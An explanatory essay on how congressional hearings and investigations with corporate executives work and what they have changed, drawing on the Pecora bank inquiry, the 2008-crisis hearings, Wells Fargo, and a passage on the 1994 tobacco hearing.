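# What congressional hearings with technology executives have actually changed

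## What a hearing can do, and how to tell whether it changed anything

At a congressional hearing, a committee of the House or Senate takes testimony from witnesses, usually in public. Committees hold hearings to gather information for new laws, oversee government agencies and investigate suspected wrongdoing, and private companies have long been among their subjects. Since 2018, the heads of the largest technology companies have testified many times on privacy, competition, child safety and artificial intelligence. Few federal laws have followed, but laws alone don't show whether the hearings mattered, because a hearing can have other effects and a law passed after a hearing may not have resulted from it.

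### Who calls a hearing, and who has to come

Congress does most of its detailed work in committees, each with its own field, such as commerce, banking or the judiciary. The majority party in each chamber supplies the chair of every committee, and the most senior committee member from the minority party is called the ranking member. The chair decides whether to hold a hearing, on what subject and when, and chooses most of the witnesses. House committees normally give a week's public notice and ask witnesses for written statements in advance, according to *How Congress Works*, an archived guide from the Democrats on the House Rules Committee. Members then question the witness under what *Hearings in the House of Representatives*, an older guide for congressional staff, calls the five-minute rule. A chief executive who answers slowly can use up a good part of a member's five minutes.

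The minority cannot convene a hearing because it holds no committee chairs. House rules let it call its own witnesses, but only at a hearing the majority is already holding. Individual members can investigate whatever they like, and some do it well, but they cannot compel answers.

That power lies in the subpoena, a legally binding order to testify or hand over documents. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), the standard handbook for congressional staff, sets out who may issue one. In the House, nearly every committee lets its chair do so alone, usually after telling or consulting the ranking member. Most Senate chairs need the ranking member's agreement to issue one without a committee vote, except the chairs of the Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs and its investigative arm, the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. On other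 Senate committees, a ranking member who objects can usually force a vote, which the majority can win by itself. The minority can therefore slow a subpoena in the Senate but cannot issue one in either chamber, so when an election changes control of a chamber, the power to compel testimony and documents passes to the other party.

Most executives appear by invitation, which they may decline, as OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman did in 2026. Committees prefer to ask first because an invitation is quicker than a subpoena and many voluntary requests get at least a partial answer. An invitation also lets the company bargain over the date, the subject and which witness it sends.

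### Hearings on bills, oversight hearings and investigations

A legislative hearing gathers evidence on a particular bill or on a subject the committee expects to write a bill about. An oversight hearing examines how a law, an agency or an industry is working. An investigation is a longer inquiry, run by staff who collect documents and interview witnesses, and a public hearing is only one part of it. Investigations usually start from an allegation of wrongdoing, and their witnesses are more likely to appear under subpoena and under oath, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Types of Committee Hearings* (2026). In practice, the categories overlap. An oversight hearing can lead to a bill, and questions about a bill can turn into an inquiry about a company.

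A committee chair typically opens an investigation of a company by sending it a letter with questions and document requests. If the company's response is inadequate, the committee can subpoena the documents. Staff also question employees and executives in private. In a transcribed interview, the witness appears voluntarily. A deposition is also transcribed, but the witness is under oath and the committee can compel attendance. In the 2025–2026 Congress, every standing House committee except the Rules Committee could take depositions, with equal questioning time for the majority and minority.

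The Congressional Research Service calls informal and voluntary methods, such as private sessions with witnesses, "the unseen but predominant components of congressional investigations". Witnesses may speak more candidly behind closed doors, and staff can find out which of them have useful information before members question them in public. A committee that has done this work arrives at the hearing with the company's own emails, so it doesn't have to rely on what members can get out of a well-prepared witness in five minutes.

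After the hearing, members can send the witness questions for the record, which the witness answers in writing. Glassman, an analyst who described committee publications for Congress, lists members' questions among the contents of the printed hearing. Few people read them, though a written answer can be more exact than a spoken one. The committee may also publish a report with its findings and documents.

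After a hearing on a bill, the next step is the markup, the session at which the committee amends the text and votes on it. The committee can also hold a hearing and never take the bill up again. A bill that gets through markup still has to pass both chambers and ordinarily needs the president's signature.

### What happens to a witness who lies or refuses

A witness who willfully lies under oath about something material commits perjury if a quorum is present at the time. The quorum for taking testimony is normally two members in the House and one in the Senate. Most statements to committees are unsworn, however, and the important law for those is 18 U.S.C. 1001. It makes a willfully false statement in a congressional investigation or review a crime whether or not the witness took an oath, with a penalty of up to five years in prison. The Congressional Research Service reads it as covering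 interviews with committee staff as well as public hearings. A separate law, 18 U.S.C. 1505, covers corrupt obstruction, which includes hiding or destroying documents.

So the absence of an oath makes less difference than viewers sometimes think. The larger gap is that these laws punish false statements, not vague ones. An executive who promises to "follow up" and never does has probably broken no law. A committee cannot bring charges itself, but it can refer a suspected lie to the Justice Department, which decides whether to prosecute.

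Refusing an invitation is lawful. Refusing a subpoena can be contempt of Congress, and Congress has three ways to respond.

The criminal route dates from 1857. The committee reports the refusal, the full House or Senate by custom approves a contempt resolution, and the presiding officer sends the matter to a federal prosecutor. The offense is a misdemeanor that carries a fine and up to a year in prison. The statute requires the prosecutor to put the case before a grand jury, but the executive branch has repeatedly claimed the discretion not to. Even a conviction may not get the committee the documents it wanted, since the sentence only punishes the witness.

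In a civil suit, a chamber of Congress asks a judge to order a witness to comply. This is slower, but its aim is to get the information, and a witness who defies the order risks contempt of court. A statute lets the Senate bring such suits against private parties. It sued the chief executive of the classified-advertising site Backpage in 2016, and later authorized a suit against the head of Steward Health Care, a hospital company. The House has no such statute but has sued anyway. In 2020, in a case over testimony from former White House counsel Donald McGahn, the full federal appeals court in Washington held that the House had standing to sue. The case settled in 2021 before the full court decided whether the House needs a statute like the Senate's.

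Finally, each chamber can itself arrest and detain a person who obstructs its work, a power lawyers call inherent contempt. It can hold a reluctant witness until the witness answers or that Congress ends. The House first used this power in 1795. Neither chamber appears to have used it since the 1930s, although Senator Sam Ervin got some results by threatening to use it during the Watergate investigation.

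The contempt cases of 2026 suggest that threatening to hold witnesses in contempt works better than doing so. In January the House Oversight Committee voted to recommend contempt charges against Bill and Hillary Clinton in its investigation of the financier and sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The Clintons then agreed to recorded depositions, and the matter never reached the House floor, according to NPR's *Committee investigating Epstein holds billionaire Leon Black in contempt of Congress* (2026). Leon Black, a co-founder of the investment firm Apollo, gave the committee a voluntary interview in June but walked out before it ended, then defied two subpoenas and sued the committee. On September 16 the House held Black in contempt, without a formal vote according to the Associated Press' *House holds billionaire Black in contempt over Epstein investigation* (2026), and left the Justice Department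 to decide whether to prosecute. Two weeks earlier, lawmakers had voted to hold two associates of a former member in contempt, according to Roll Call's *House finds Cherfilus-McCormick associates in contempt* (2026).

Prosecution is rare, and a conviction may not last. Steve Bannon and Peter Navarro, both former advisers to Donald Trump, each served four months in prison for defying the House committee that investigated the January 6, 2021 attack on the Capitol. Under Trump's second administration, the Justice Department asked a court to erase Bannon's conviction. A judge refused on August 26, 2026, though that refusal may not be final, according to the Associated Press' *Judge, for now, refuses to dismiss Steve Bannon's conviction* (2026). The department asked again in early November, and Bannon's lawyers did not oppose the request. NPR's *Both sides now?* (2026) quotes the department's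 position that the judge had no authority to refuse. The request was still pending on November 11.

None of these people ran a technology company, but the same lesson applies to executives who do. The force of a criminal referral depends on how much the current administration wants to pursue it, so a chief executive on good terms with the White House has less to fear from one. A Senate committee may do better to bring a civil suit against such a witness.

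### What Congress may not ask

Congress can investigate because it makes laws, and its inquiries have to serve lawmaking. The leading case is *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927), which arose from a Senate inquiry into why the attorney general had failed to prosecute people involved in the Teapot Dome oil scandal. The attorney general's brother, a private citizen, refused to testify. A lower court sided with him, reasoning that the Senate was really putting the attorney general on trial. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It held that the power to inquire, and to enforce the inquiry, is "an essential and appropriate auxiliary to the legislative function", and presumed that the Senate's purpose was to legislate.

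*Watkins v. United States* (1957) limits Congress's power to investigate. The Court overturned a contempt conviction because the witness had not received a fair explanation of how the questions related to the subject of the inquiry. It added that Congress has no general authority to expose people's private affairs, and that exposure alone is not a legitimate purpose. In *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), a dispute over a sitting president's financial records, the Court repeated that Congress may not use subpoenas for law enforcement. It also told judges to examine demands for a president's papers more strictly than other demands. Companies have sometimes hoped for the same protection, but the Congressional Research Service finds nothing in the opinion to suggest that the Court meant to change the older test, which is more generous to Congress, for anyone else.

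An inquiry into a large industry will nearly always pass that test, since Congress could regulate the industry if it chose. Many hearings have no predictable outcome, and the law does not require one. The Court said in 1975 that for a valid inquiry "there need be no predictable end result".

Individual witnesses may invoke the Fifth Amendment to refuse to give testimony that could help convict them of a crime. A corporation has no such right, and a witness usually cannot withhold existing business records merely because their contents are damaging. If a witness refuses to testify, a committee can vote by a two-thirds majority to seek a court order that compels the testimony but bars prosecutors from using it against the witness.

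The First Amendment has protected companies more through politics than through the courts. The Supreme Court has never relied on it to strike down a congressional subpoena. But in 1971, the president of CBS refused to hand over unused film from a documentary about the Pentagon. A House committee voted to hold him in contempt, but the full House declined to do so. Several members feared a chilling effect on the press.

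Two objections that company lawyers often raise, attorney-client privilege and trade secrecy, are weaker in Congress than in court. Attorney-client privilege, which keeps a client's confidential talks with a lawyer out of evidence, comes from judge-made law, and committees have long held that they may choose whether to accept it. The Supreme Court wrote in *Mazars* that witnesses have "long been understood" to keep such privileges, but that passage was not part of the binding decision, and its meaning is disputed. Trade secrets get no general exemption either. The federal Trade Secrets Act restricts what government employees disclose, and courts have held that laws against public disclosure do not justify withholding material from Congress. In practice the two sides negotiate, and a committee may accept redactions. Sometimes a company asks for a "friendly subpoena" so that it can hand over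 confidential material under legal compulsion.

### Four outcomes and four questions about cause

A hearing with an executive can be followed by a law, an enforcement case or court ruling, a change at the company, or nothing that anyone can trace. More than one of these can follow the same hearing.

A law means a statute in force. Bills, which members introduce in large numbers, do not count. In technology hearings the argument is often about Section 230, a 1996 law that shields online services from most liability for what their users post. Its defenders say sites full of other people's posts could not operate without it. Its critics, who come from both parties and want different things, say it lets companies escape responsibility for harm.

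Enforcement includes cases brought by federal agencies, states or private parties. A change at the company may be a new product setting, an abandoned practice, an executive's departure or a voluntary commitment. A voluntary commitment is a public promise with no legal duty behind it unless a regulator or court adds one, so it is worth checking again a year later. "No traceable change" does not rule out an effect, because a hearing may make a company more careful or persuade a senator without leaving any record.

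Sequence alone proves little. Hearings tend to come after scandals, and a scandal also sets regulators, reporters and plaintiffs' lawyers to work, so a fine that arrives six months after a hearing may simply have the same cause as the hearing. Four questions help to separate them:

1. What was already under way before the committee took an interest?
2. What did the inquiry bring out that was new?
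3. Who acted on it, and did they cite it?
4. How long did it take?

The third question usually yields the best evidence, because a complaint that quotes a document from the committee's files can be traced to the committee. Timing is the least reliable guide. A change announced the week of a hearing may have been in preparation for months, and a change made ten years later could have many other causes, though the hearing may still be one of them.

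In this invented case, a company called Halden sells doorbell cameras. In January a newspaper reports that Halden's employees have been watching customers' videos, and in February the Federal Trade Commission opens an inquiry. In April a Senate committee demands documents, which include a two-year-old email in which an engineer warned the chief executive that employees were watching customers' videos. At a televised hearing in June, the chief executive apologizes and announces that employees will no longer have access to the videos. A senator introduces a bill, but it never gets a markup. In October the commission sues Halden and its chief executive, quoting the email in its complaint. The following spring, after a bad year for sales, the chief executive resigns.

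The hearing did not produce a law. The commission brought an enforcement case, and it would probably have brought some version of it anyway, since it had started first. But the email was new, the commission quoted it, and it helps explain why the chief executive became a defendant. Most of the credit for that belongs to the April document demand, and very little to the June hearing. Whether the committee can take credit for the new limit on access depends on when Halden's engineers built it, which the broadcast would not have shown. If they finished in March, the hearing only gave the company a good day to announce it. If they began in May, with the hearing already scheduled, the committee has a fair claim. The resignation came nine months after the hearing, and falling sales are an obvious alternative explanation. The committee should not be credited with it unless a board member or a document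 connects the two.

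## Bank investigations after the crashes of 1929 and 2008

People who believe hearings can change the law usually point first to the Senate Banking Committee's investigation of Wall Street from 1932 to 1934. The head of one of the country's largest banks resigned six days after he began testifying, and Congress passed three major financial laws before the investigation ended. Kuttner (2026), a journalist who was the committee's chief investigator in the 1970s, gives the investigation much of the credit for all three laws, but the dates support only part of that claim.

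### A weak start

President Herbert Hoover worried that "bear raiders", speculators who profit when prices fall, were undoing attempts to revive the stock market. He asked senators to investigate, and the Senate authorized the inquiry on March 2, 1932. Bankers refused to hand over internal records, witnesses easily evaded questions, and the committee made little progress for eleven months, according to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Subcommittee on Senate Resolutions 84 and 239 (The Pecora Committee)*.

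The subcommittee in charge retained Ferdinand Pecora, a former chief assistant district attorney in New York, on January 24, 1933, according to the Senate Committee on Banking and Currency's final report, *Stock Exchange Practices* (1934). Three lawyers had led the questioning before him. Pecora had very little time, since the inquiry's authority was due to lapse in early March and most of the senators showed little interest in renewing it.

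Pecora's main advantage over the earlier lawyers was documentary evidence. He subpoenaed the records of National City Bank, the predecessor of today's Citibank, including the minutes of directors' meetings, and Kuttner says he obtained some documents by bluffing when the bank's lawyers might have withheld them. Twelve accountants spent twelve days and nights examining the bank's ledgers, according to Time's *Damnation of Mitchell* (1933). Pecora could not interview the bank's executives before the hearing, as committee staff would normally do now, so he had to improvise his questions from the documents.

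Pecora had also learned from a first set of hearings, on the collapse of Samuel Insull's utility companies, not to open with complicated securities deals. According to *The Hellhound of Wall Street* (Perino, 2012), he decided to begin with money and privilege, which reporters and bored senators could follow, and leave the harder material for later in the week. He banned photographers from the room because they had distracted witnesses.

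### Charles Mitchell's six days

Charles Mitchell, National City's chairman, began testifying on February 21, 1933. Questioned by Pecora, he confirmed that he had received more than $1.1 million for 1929. He also admitted selling 18,000 shares of the bank's stock at a loss of $2.8 million to a family member, later identified as his wife. Because of this paper loss, he owed no income tax for 1929.

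Other admissions concerned the bank's treatment of its customers and staff. National City sold stocks and bonds to the public through an affiliate, the National City Company. In 1929 the affiliate's salesmen sold 1.9 million shares of the bank's own stock for about $650 million. After the crash, the bank lent $2.4 million to about twenty of its officers to help them keep their shares. By the time of the hearings, they had repaid only 5 percent. Ordinary employees were still paying, out of their salaries, for stock they had bought at $200 a share and that now traded at around $30.

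The Cuban sugar loans are the best example of how Pecora used documents. National City had lent heavily to sugar companies before the industry collapsed. In 1927 it issued new stock, and its affiliate used $25 million of the proceeds to buy into a sugar holding company, which then paid off the bank's loans. This rid the bank of its bad debts, but the same stockholders now owned a sugar company through the affiliate. By 1933 the affiliate had written the investment down to $1.

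Pecora asked whether the directors had known in 1927 that the loans were bad. Mitchell conceded only that they were "bad short-term loans". Pecora then read out a resolution that the affiliate's directors had passed the month before the deal, which left the sugar investment out of the profits used to calculate executives' bonuses. This looked very much as if they expected a loss. Mitchell replied that an earlier management had made the loans, so the current one should neither gain nor suffer by them. The hearing transcript, the Senate Committee on Banking and Currency's *Stock Exchange Practices* (1933), shows a less one-sided exchange than later accounts suggest. Mitchell pointed out, for example, that the new stock had gone to the bank's existing shareholders and not to the general public, though he could not recall anyone telling those shareholders what the money was for.

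Pecora also had Hugh Baker, the affiliate's president, read aloud an internal memo from 1923 that warned of Peru's "flagrant disregard of guarantees". The company had later sold Peruvian bonds to its customers. Edgar Brown, a small investor from Pennsylvania, testified next. He had exchanged $225,000 in government bonds for a portfolio the company chose. Its salesmen talked him out of selling as prices fell, and he lost everything.

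Mitchell and Baker both resigned on Monday, February 27. The case that the hearing caused their resignations is about as strong as such cases get. National City's directors had discussed replacing Mitchell right after the 1929 crash but kept him for more than three years, partly out of loyalty and partly because they thought nobody else could run the bank as well. They already knew about most of the conduct because they had approved it, so the new element was publicity.

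The bank's defenders thought the publicity was reckless. Banks were limiting withdrawals or closing across several states that week, and bankers complained to Time that senators were endangering what confidence remained. They also noted that National City's depositors had lost nothing.

Prosecutors charged Mitchell with criminal tax evasion based on his testimony. A jury acquitted him, and he later paid a million dollars to settle civil charges, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Man Who Busted the ‘Banksters’*.

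### J.P. Morgan's friends and taxes

The Mitchell hearings saved the investigation. In April 1933 the new Democratic Senate widened it to cover private banks, and President Franklin Roosevelt, who met Pecora repeatedly, suggested calling J.P. Morgan Jr. to testify. The committee questioned Morgan and his partners between May 23 and June 9.

J.P. Morgan & Co.'s records included what became known as the "preferred lists". In early 1929 the firm bought 1.25 million shares of a new railroad holding company, Alleghany Corporation, at $20 each and offered many of them at the same price to selected people. John Raskob, chairman of the Democratic National Committee, took 2,000. He wrote to thank the firm and said he hoped for "opportunities for me to reciprocate". The shares traded as high as $33 that day, giving him a paper profit of about $26,000. The list also included the treasurer of the Republican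 National Committee and William Woodin, who had become Roosevelt's Treasury secretary by the time the list became public. Former president Calvin Coolidge was on another list.

George Whitney, a Morgan partner, denied that the firm expected any direct return. Senator James Couzens replied that he had never heard of anybody so altruistic.

Morgan's taxes drew a bigger public reaction. Tax Notes' *Pecora Hearings Spark Tax Morality, Tax Reform Debate* (2003) recounts that neither he nor any of his partners had paid US income tax for 1931 or 1932. This was legal because the firm's net worth had fallen from $119 million in 1929 to $53 million in 1931, and the partners could set those losses against their other income. Pecora showed that they had also gained an extra year to use a $21 million loss by admitting a new partner on January 2, 1931, instead of December 31. The tax bureau had passed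 some returns without examining them because they came from Morgan's office.

Congress was then working on Roosevelt's industrial recovery bill. Within weeks, lawmakers added limits on deducting investment losses and on carrying them into later years, and a House committee set up a separate inquiry into tax avoidance that led to further changes in 1934. This is the investigation's clearest example of testimony leading to legislation. The investigating committee reported that the tax bureau had assessed more than $2 million in back taxes and penalties as a direct result of the hearings, eight times what the investigation cost.

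### How much of the New Deal's financial law came from the hearings

The Securities Act of May 1933 required companies that sell stocks and bonds to the public to disclose the relevant facts about those securities. The Banking Act of June 1933, usually called Glass-Steagall, separated commercial banks, which take deposits and make loans, from investment banks, which underwrite and sell securities. It also created federal deposit insurance. The Securities Exchange Act of June 1934 put stock exchanges under federal regulation and created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

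All three laws came partly from the crash, the bank failures and the election of 1932. In June 1932, seven months before Pecora joined the investigation, the Democratic platform promised disclosure for new securities, federal regulation of exchanges and the separation of banks from their securities affiliates. After the party won the presidency and both chambers of Congress, some version of each law was likely.

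Glass-Steagall was the law that the hearings influenced least. Senator Carter Glass introduced his banking bill in January 1932, according to Maues's *Banking Act of 1933 (Glass-Steagall)*. The Senate passed it by 54 votes to 9 on January 25, 1933, the day after Pecora was retained and four weeks before Mitchell testified. *Banking Bill* (1933), a wire report in the Manawatu Standard, shows that this version already split banks from their securities affiliates. The House did not act before that Congress ended, so Glass had to start again in the next one. Glass had blamed Mitchell for the crash as early as November 1929. He sat on Pecora's subcommittee but never attended the Mitchell hearings, and he complained that the Morgan hearings were a circus.

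The investigation may still have affected the details. The final act prohibited banks from lending to their own executives, as National City had done, and made private banks like Morgan's choose between deposits and securities. The investigation also probably made the act harder to resist. Maues writes that separating commercial and investment banking was not controversial in 1933. The fight was over deposit insurance, which drew veto threats from Roosevelt and had little to do with anything Pecora uncovered.

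The hearings more plausibly contributed to the Securities Act. The committee called its exposure of misleading prospectuses one of the most important grounds for the law, and the National City evidence came out three months before Roosevelt signed it. Morgan's testimony began only four days before the signing, too late to matter much.

The Securities Exchange Act was the last of the three and the one the investigation influenced most. The New York Stock Exchange had fended off every earlier attempt to regulate it. Pecora had been at work for a year when Roosevelt asked Congress for a law on February 9, 1934, in a message reprinted by the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce (1934). Duncan Fletcher, the chairman of the investigating committee, sponsored the Senate bill. The act prohibits officers and directors from selling their own company's stock short, which would let them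 gain if its price fell. This rule fairly clearly came from the committee's examination in late 1933 of how Albert Wiggin, the former head of Chase National Bank, had shorted his own bank's stock.

James Landis, one of the main drafters of these laws, wrote of Pecora, "We built completely on his work." Benjamin Cohen, another drafter, recalled bankers as "so discredited in the public eye that Congress was ready to pass anything". Kuttner quotes both and also cites Joel Seligman, a historian of the SEC, for the view that effective securities legislation might not have passed without the public support that Pecora roused. The hearings probably made the securities laws stronger and harder to oppose, though Congress was going to pass something anyway.

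### Whether the charge against the banks was right

A hearing can help pass a law based on a mistake. Much of the case for Glass-Steagall was that banks with securities affiliates had a conflict of interest, because they could turn bad loans into securities and sell them to trusting customers.

*Is the Glass-Steagall Act Justified?* (Kroszner and Rajan, 1994) compared securities underwritten before 1933 by commercial banks with those underwritten by investment banks, which had no loans to get rid of. If commercial banks had been fooling the public, their securities should have performed worse, but the paper found no evidence that they did. Investors seem to have understood the conflict of interest and allowed for it, which pushed banks toward underwriting higher-quality securities. *Organization Structure and Credibility* (Kroszner and Rajan, 1995) found that banks got better prices when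 they kept their underwriting more separate from their lending. This evidence suggests that some internal separation made sense, but that the market was already rewarding it.

Arthur Wilmarth, a law professor, disagrees. In *Prelude to Glass-Steagall* (2016), he describes abusive practices at National City and Chase in the 1920s and urges policymakers to reconsider separating commercial and investment banking. In a later book, reviewed by the Richmond Fed, he argues that banks combining the two businesses sold risky securities to poorly informed investors in both the 1920s and the 2000s.

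Both findings could be true, because Kroszner and Rajan measured an average and Wilmarth studied two of the worst offenders. The committee had also focused on the worst offenders. Senator Peter Norbeck, its chairman at the time, said that it picked National City partly for its "recognized leadership in the orgy of speculation". Choosing banks this way is sensible for finding wrongdoing, but it doesn't reliably show how common wrongdoing is.

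### The bank chiefs in 2009 and the Levin investigation

The best-known early hearing after the 2008 crisis had none of Pecora's preparation. On February 11, 2009, the chief executives of eight large banks that had taken federal rescue money appeared together before the House Financial Services Committee, which had about seventy members. Vikram Pandit of Citigroup promised to take a salary of $1 a year until the bank was profitable again. Limits on bonuses at rescued banks became law six days later as part of the economic stimulus bill, but the Senate had approved a version of them the day before the hearing.

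Kuttner considers the Congressional Oversight Panel, which Congress created to oversee the rescue money, the nearest equivalent to Pecora's committee, though a weak one. "We had no subpoena power and no authority to swear in witnesses," its deputy chair, Damon Silvers, told him. The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, under Carl Levin, a Michigan Democrat, had both powers and was a closer equivalent. The Levin Center's *Ferdinand Pecora and the 1929 Stock Market Crash* (2023) emphasizes the staff's role in Pecora's success, and Levin also relied on his staff.

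The subcommittee began its investigation in November 2008 and held no hearings on the crisis until April 2010. In the meantime, its staff, working for Levin and the senior Republican, Tom Coburn, collected millions of pages of documents and conducted more than 150 interviews and depositions. They chose one example of each thing that had gone wrong, and the senators then held four hearings in two weeks. The first was on Washington Mutual, a failed mortgage lender, the second on the regulator that had supervised it, and the third on the agencies that had given high credit ratings to risky mortgage securities. The last, on April 27, was on the investment bank Goldman Sachs.

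That hearing ran for more than ten hours. Senators questioned traders and executives about Goldman's emails, and Levin returned repeatedly to one in which an executive crudely disparaged Timberwolf, a mortgage investment that Goldman kept selling afterward. Lloyd Blankfein, the chief executive, argued that Goldman was a market maker, buying from and selling to professional investors who knew what risk they wanted, and that it did not owe them its opinion of the product.

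In July 2010 Goldman paid $550 million to settle an SEC lawsuit that predated the hearing. The SEC had warned Goldman of likely charges in 2009 and sued on April 16, 2010, eleven days before the hearing. The suit concerned Abacus, another mortgage investment. Goldman had not told buyers that a hedge fund betting against Abacus had helped choose what went into it. Levin's subcommittee sent its own findings to the Justice Department, but prosecutors decided in 2012 not to bring a case. Goldman set up an internal committee on business standards and published its recommendations in 2011. Blankfein remained chief executive until 2018.

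Levin's influence on the law is easier to trace. Congress was already working on the bill that became the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010. The House had passed its version in December 2009, and in January 2010 President Barack Obama had endorsed the "Volcker rule", which stops banks from trading for their own profit. Levin and Senator Jeff Merkley wrote a stricter version of that rule, much of which went into the final act. They also won the inclusion of Section 621, which targets the kind of conduct the Goldman hearing had examined. With some exceptions, it prohibits firms that create and sell asset-backed securities (investments built from loans such as mortgages) from betting against them for a year after the sale.

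The act gave the SEC 270 days to write a rule implementing Section 621. The agency proposed one in 2011 but did not adopt it, then proposed another in January 2023 and adopted it that November. The rule applies to securities sold from June 2025, fifteen years after the Goldman hearing and nearly four years after Levin's death. An investigation can lead to a law that has no practical effect for years if nobody keeps pressing the responsible agency to implement it.

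### Wells Fargo in 2016

John Stumpf of Wells Fargo, one of the eight chief executives who testified in 2009, returned to Congress to answer questions about his bank's sales practices. Under pressure to meet sales targets, employees had opened as many as two million accounts that customers may not have authorized. The *Los Angeles Times* had reported on the sales pressure in 2013, and the city of Los Angeles sued in 2015. On September 8, 2016, the bank agreed to pay $185 million to the city and two federal regulators. By then it had fired about 5,300 employees over five years, but no senior executive had lost any pay.

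Stumpf appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on September 20. Senators of both parties asked why he and Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the division responsible, were keeping their bonuses. Stumpf said this was up to the board. Senator Elizabeth Warren told him to resign. A week later the board announced that Stumpf would forfeit about $41 million in stock awards and Tolstedt about $19 million. Stumpf faced the House Financial Services Committee on September 29, where members were just as critical, and retired on October 12. In 2017 the board took back another $28 million from him.

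The accounts, the firings and the penalty were all public before the first hearing, so the senators had little new evidence to offer. But they made a specific demand of Stumpf in person, on television, and the board met it within seven days after years of doing nothing of the kind. The hearing very likely caused the board to act, or at least to act so quickly. The heavier sanctions came from regulators and took longer. In 2018 the Federal Reserve stopped the bank from growing, a restriction that lasted until 2025, and in 2020 another regulator barred Stumpf from the banking industry and fined him $17.5 million.

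Congress passed no law in response to the Wells Fargo hearings. Members had complained there that the bank's contracts forced customers into private arbitration instead of court. In July 2017 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule that would have let customers join class-action suits despite such clauses, but Congress voted to cancel it that autumn, before companies had to comply. California, however, passed a law in 2017 that restricts banks from using an arbitration clause to block suits over accounts opened fraudulently in a customer's name.

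## The tobacco hearing of 1994 and the fifteen years to a law

The most famous hearing with company executives also came fifteen years before the law that people usually connect with it. On April 14, 1994, the heads of seven US tobacco companies told a House subcommittee under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the power to regulate tobacco in June 2009. The subcommittee's investigation lasted only until the end of 1994, and most of the events between the hearing and the law took place in court.

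### What the subcommittee already had

Henry Waxman, a California Democrat, chaired the House Subcommittee on Health and the Environment, which began a series of tobacco hearings in July 1993. In February 1994 ABC News reported that cigarette makers were artificially raising nicotine levels, and Philip Morris sued the network for $10 billion. Also that February, FDA head David Kessler raised the possibility of regulating cigarettes as drugs.

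His difficulty was that a product counts as a drug mainly if its seller intends it to treat disease or affect the body, and the companies said nicotine just occurred naturally in the leaf. On March 25 Kessler (1994), in *Statement on Nicotine-Containing Cigarettes*, gave Waxman's subcommittee the evidence of intent he had so far. It included more than thirty patents, several for adding nicotine to tobacco, filters or wrappers, and one for a process that could more than double the nicotine in a blend. In a 1972 memo, a Philip Morris research supervisor advised colleagues to think of the cigarette as "a dispenser for a dose unit of nicotine". FDA laboratories had also tested three varieties of one brand and found the highest concentration of nicotine in the one advertised as having the lowest yield.

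Kessler acknowledged gaps in the evidence. A patent does not show that a company uses the process, and he told the subcommittee that the agency could not yet prove intent. He also asked Congress for guidance, warning that treating nicotine as a drug might force cigarettes off the market, a warning that hurt the agency six years later.

The subcommittee also had a study by Victor DeNoble, a psychologist whom Philip Morris employed from 1980 to 1984 to test nicotine and similar chemicals on rats. The rats pressed a lever to get nicotine, which is a standard laboratory sign that a drug may be addictive. DeNoble submitted the study to a journal in 1983 and then withdrew it. Waxman released it on March 31, 1994 (*Nicotine Study Suppressed, Waxman Says*, Los Angeles Times, 1994). Philip Morris denied that the study showed addiction or that the company had suppressed it. DeNoble could not yet answer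 in public because he had signed a lifelong secrecy agreement. He later testified that when Philip Morris closed his laboratory, it told him the work was inconsistent with the industry's position in litigation (*Written Direct Testimony of Victor J. DeNoble*).

Waxman invited the chief executives the same day he released the study. Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat on the subcommittee, said he would support subpoenas if they did not come, but the heads of all seven companies attended.

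### Seven sworn answers

The witnesses were William Campbell of Philip Morris USA, James Johnston of R.J. Reynolds, Joseph Taddeo of U.S. Tobacco, Andrew Tisch of Lorillard, Edward Horrigan of Liggett, Thomas Sandefur of Brown & Williamson and Donald Johnston of American Tobacco. Waxman put them under oath, according to the transcript in Frontline's *Nicotine and Tobacco*.

The executives had come mainly to rebut Kessler. They said that their companies did not spike cigarettes and that manufacturing removed nicotine. They also said the only nicotine from outside the tobacco came in the alcohol used to apply flavorings, in amounts too small to matter. Campbell pointed out that Philip Morris had spent more than $300 million developing a nearly nicotine-free cigarette, which failed. This was a serious defense, and Kessler had conceded that he could not show the companies used the patents. But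 the executives acknowledged that they could change nicotine levels by blending different tobaccos.

Wyden then asked each of them in turn, yes or no, whether he believed nicotine was not addictive. Six said they believed it was not. James Johnston said cigarettes did not meet "the classic definitions of addiction" because they did not intoxicate anyone, and Wyden told him he would take that as a no.

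Johnston dismissed the surgeon general's estimate of more than 400,000 deaths a year from smoking as "computer generated". Asked whether smoking caused lung cancer, he said that it might and that he did not know. Tisch stood by his earlier testimony that he did not believe smoking caused cancer. When Waxman asked, he said he understood how isolated that position left him.

Two less famous exchanges had more practical value. Campbell agreed to release DeNoble from his secrecy agreement, and DeNoble testified to the subcommittee two weeks later. The executives also agreed, under pressure, to hand over their animal research and internal memos, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cigarette Chiefs Steadfastly Deny Smoking Kills* (1994). James Johnston tried to hold back trade secrets until members threatened a subpoena. But when Waxman asked Philip Morris in June for documents on nicotine manipulation,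 the company refused to provide nearly all of them, he told the House a year later.

Campbell called the session "theater bordering on circus", much as Senator Glass had complained about the Morgan hearings in 1933.

### The Brown & Williamson papers

The most damaging documents reached the subcommittee only after the hearing. Merrell Williams, a paralegal in Louisville, Kentucky, had secretly copied Brown & Williamson's confidential papers while sorting them for the company's law firm. The firm sued him in September 1993, and a Kentucky court ordered him not to disclose anything. In spring 1994 the papers still reached Richard Scruggs, a lawyer preparing a tobacco lawsuit for the state of Mississippi. Scruggs and the state's attorney general, Mike Moore, passed them to Waxman.

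On May 5 Waxman asked Brown & Williamson for its nicotine research from the 1960s. Two days later, newspapers began publishing stories based on the company's papers. The stories suggested that its managers had known by 1963 that smoking was addictive and could cause serious disease. In a memo from that year, the company's general counsel described the business as selling "nicotine, an addictive drug". Sandefur had sworn three weeks before the stories appeared that he believed nicotine was not addictive.

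Brown & Williamson tried to get the papers back by serving subpoenas on Waxman and Wyden. Federal judge Greene (1994) threw the subpoenas out on June 6 in *Maddox v. Williams*. The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause protects members of Congress from having to answer elsewhere for their legislative work. Greene held that it let the subcommittee keep and use even stolen papers, provided the members took no part in the theft. The appeals court agreed in *Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp. v. Williams* (Silberman, 1995).

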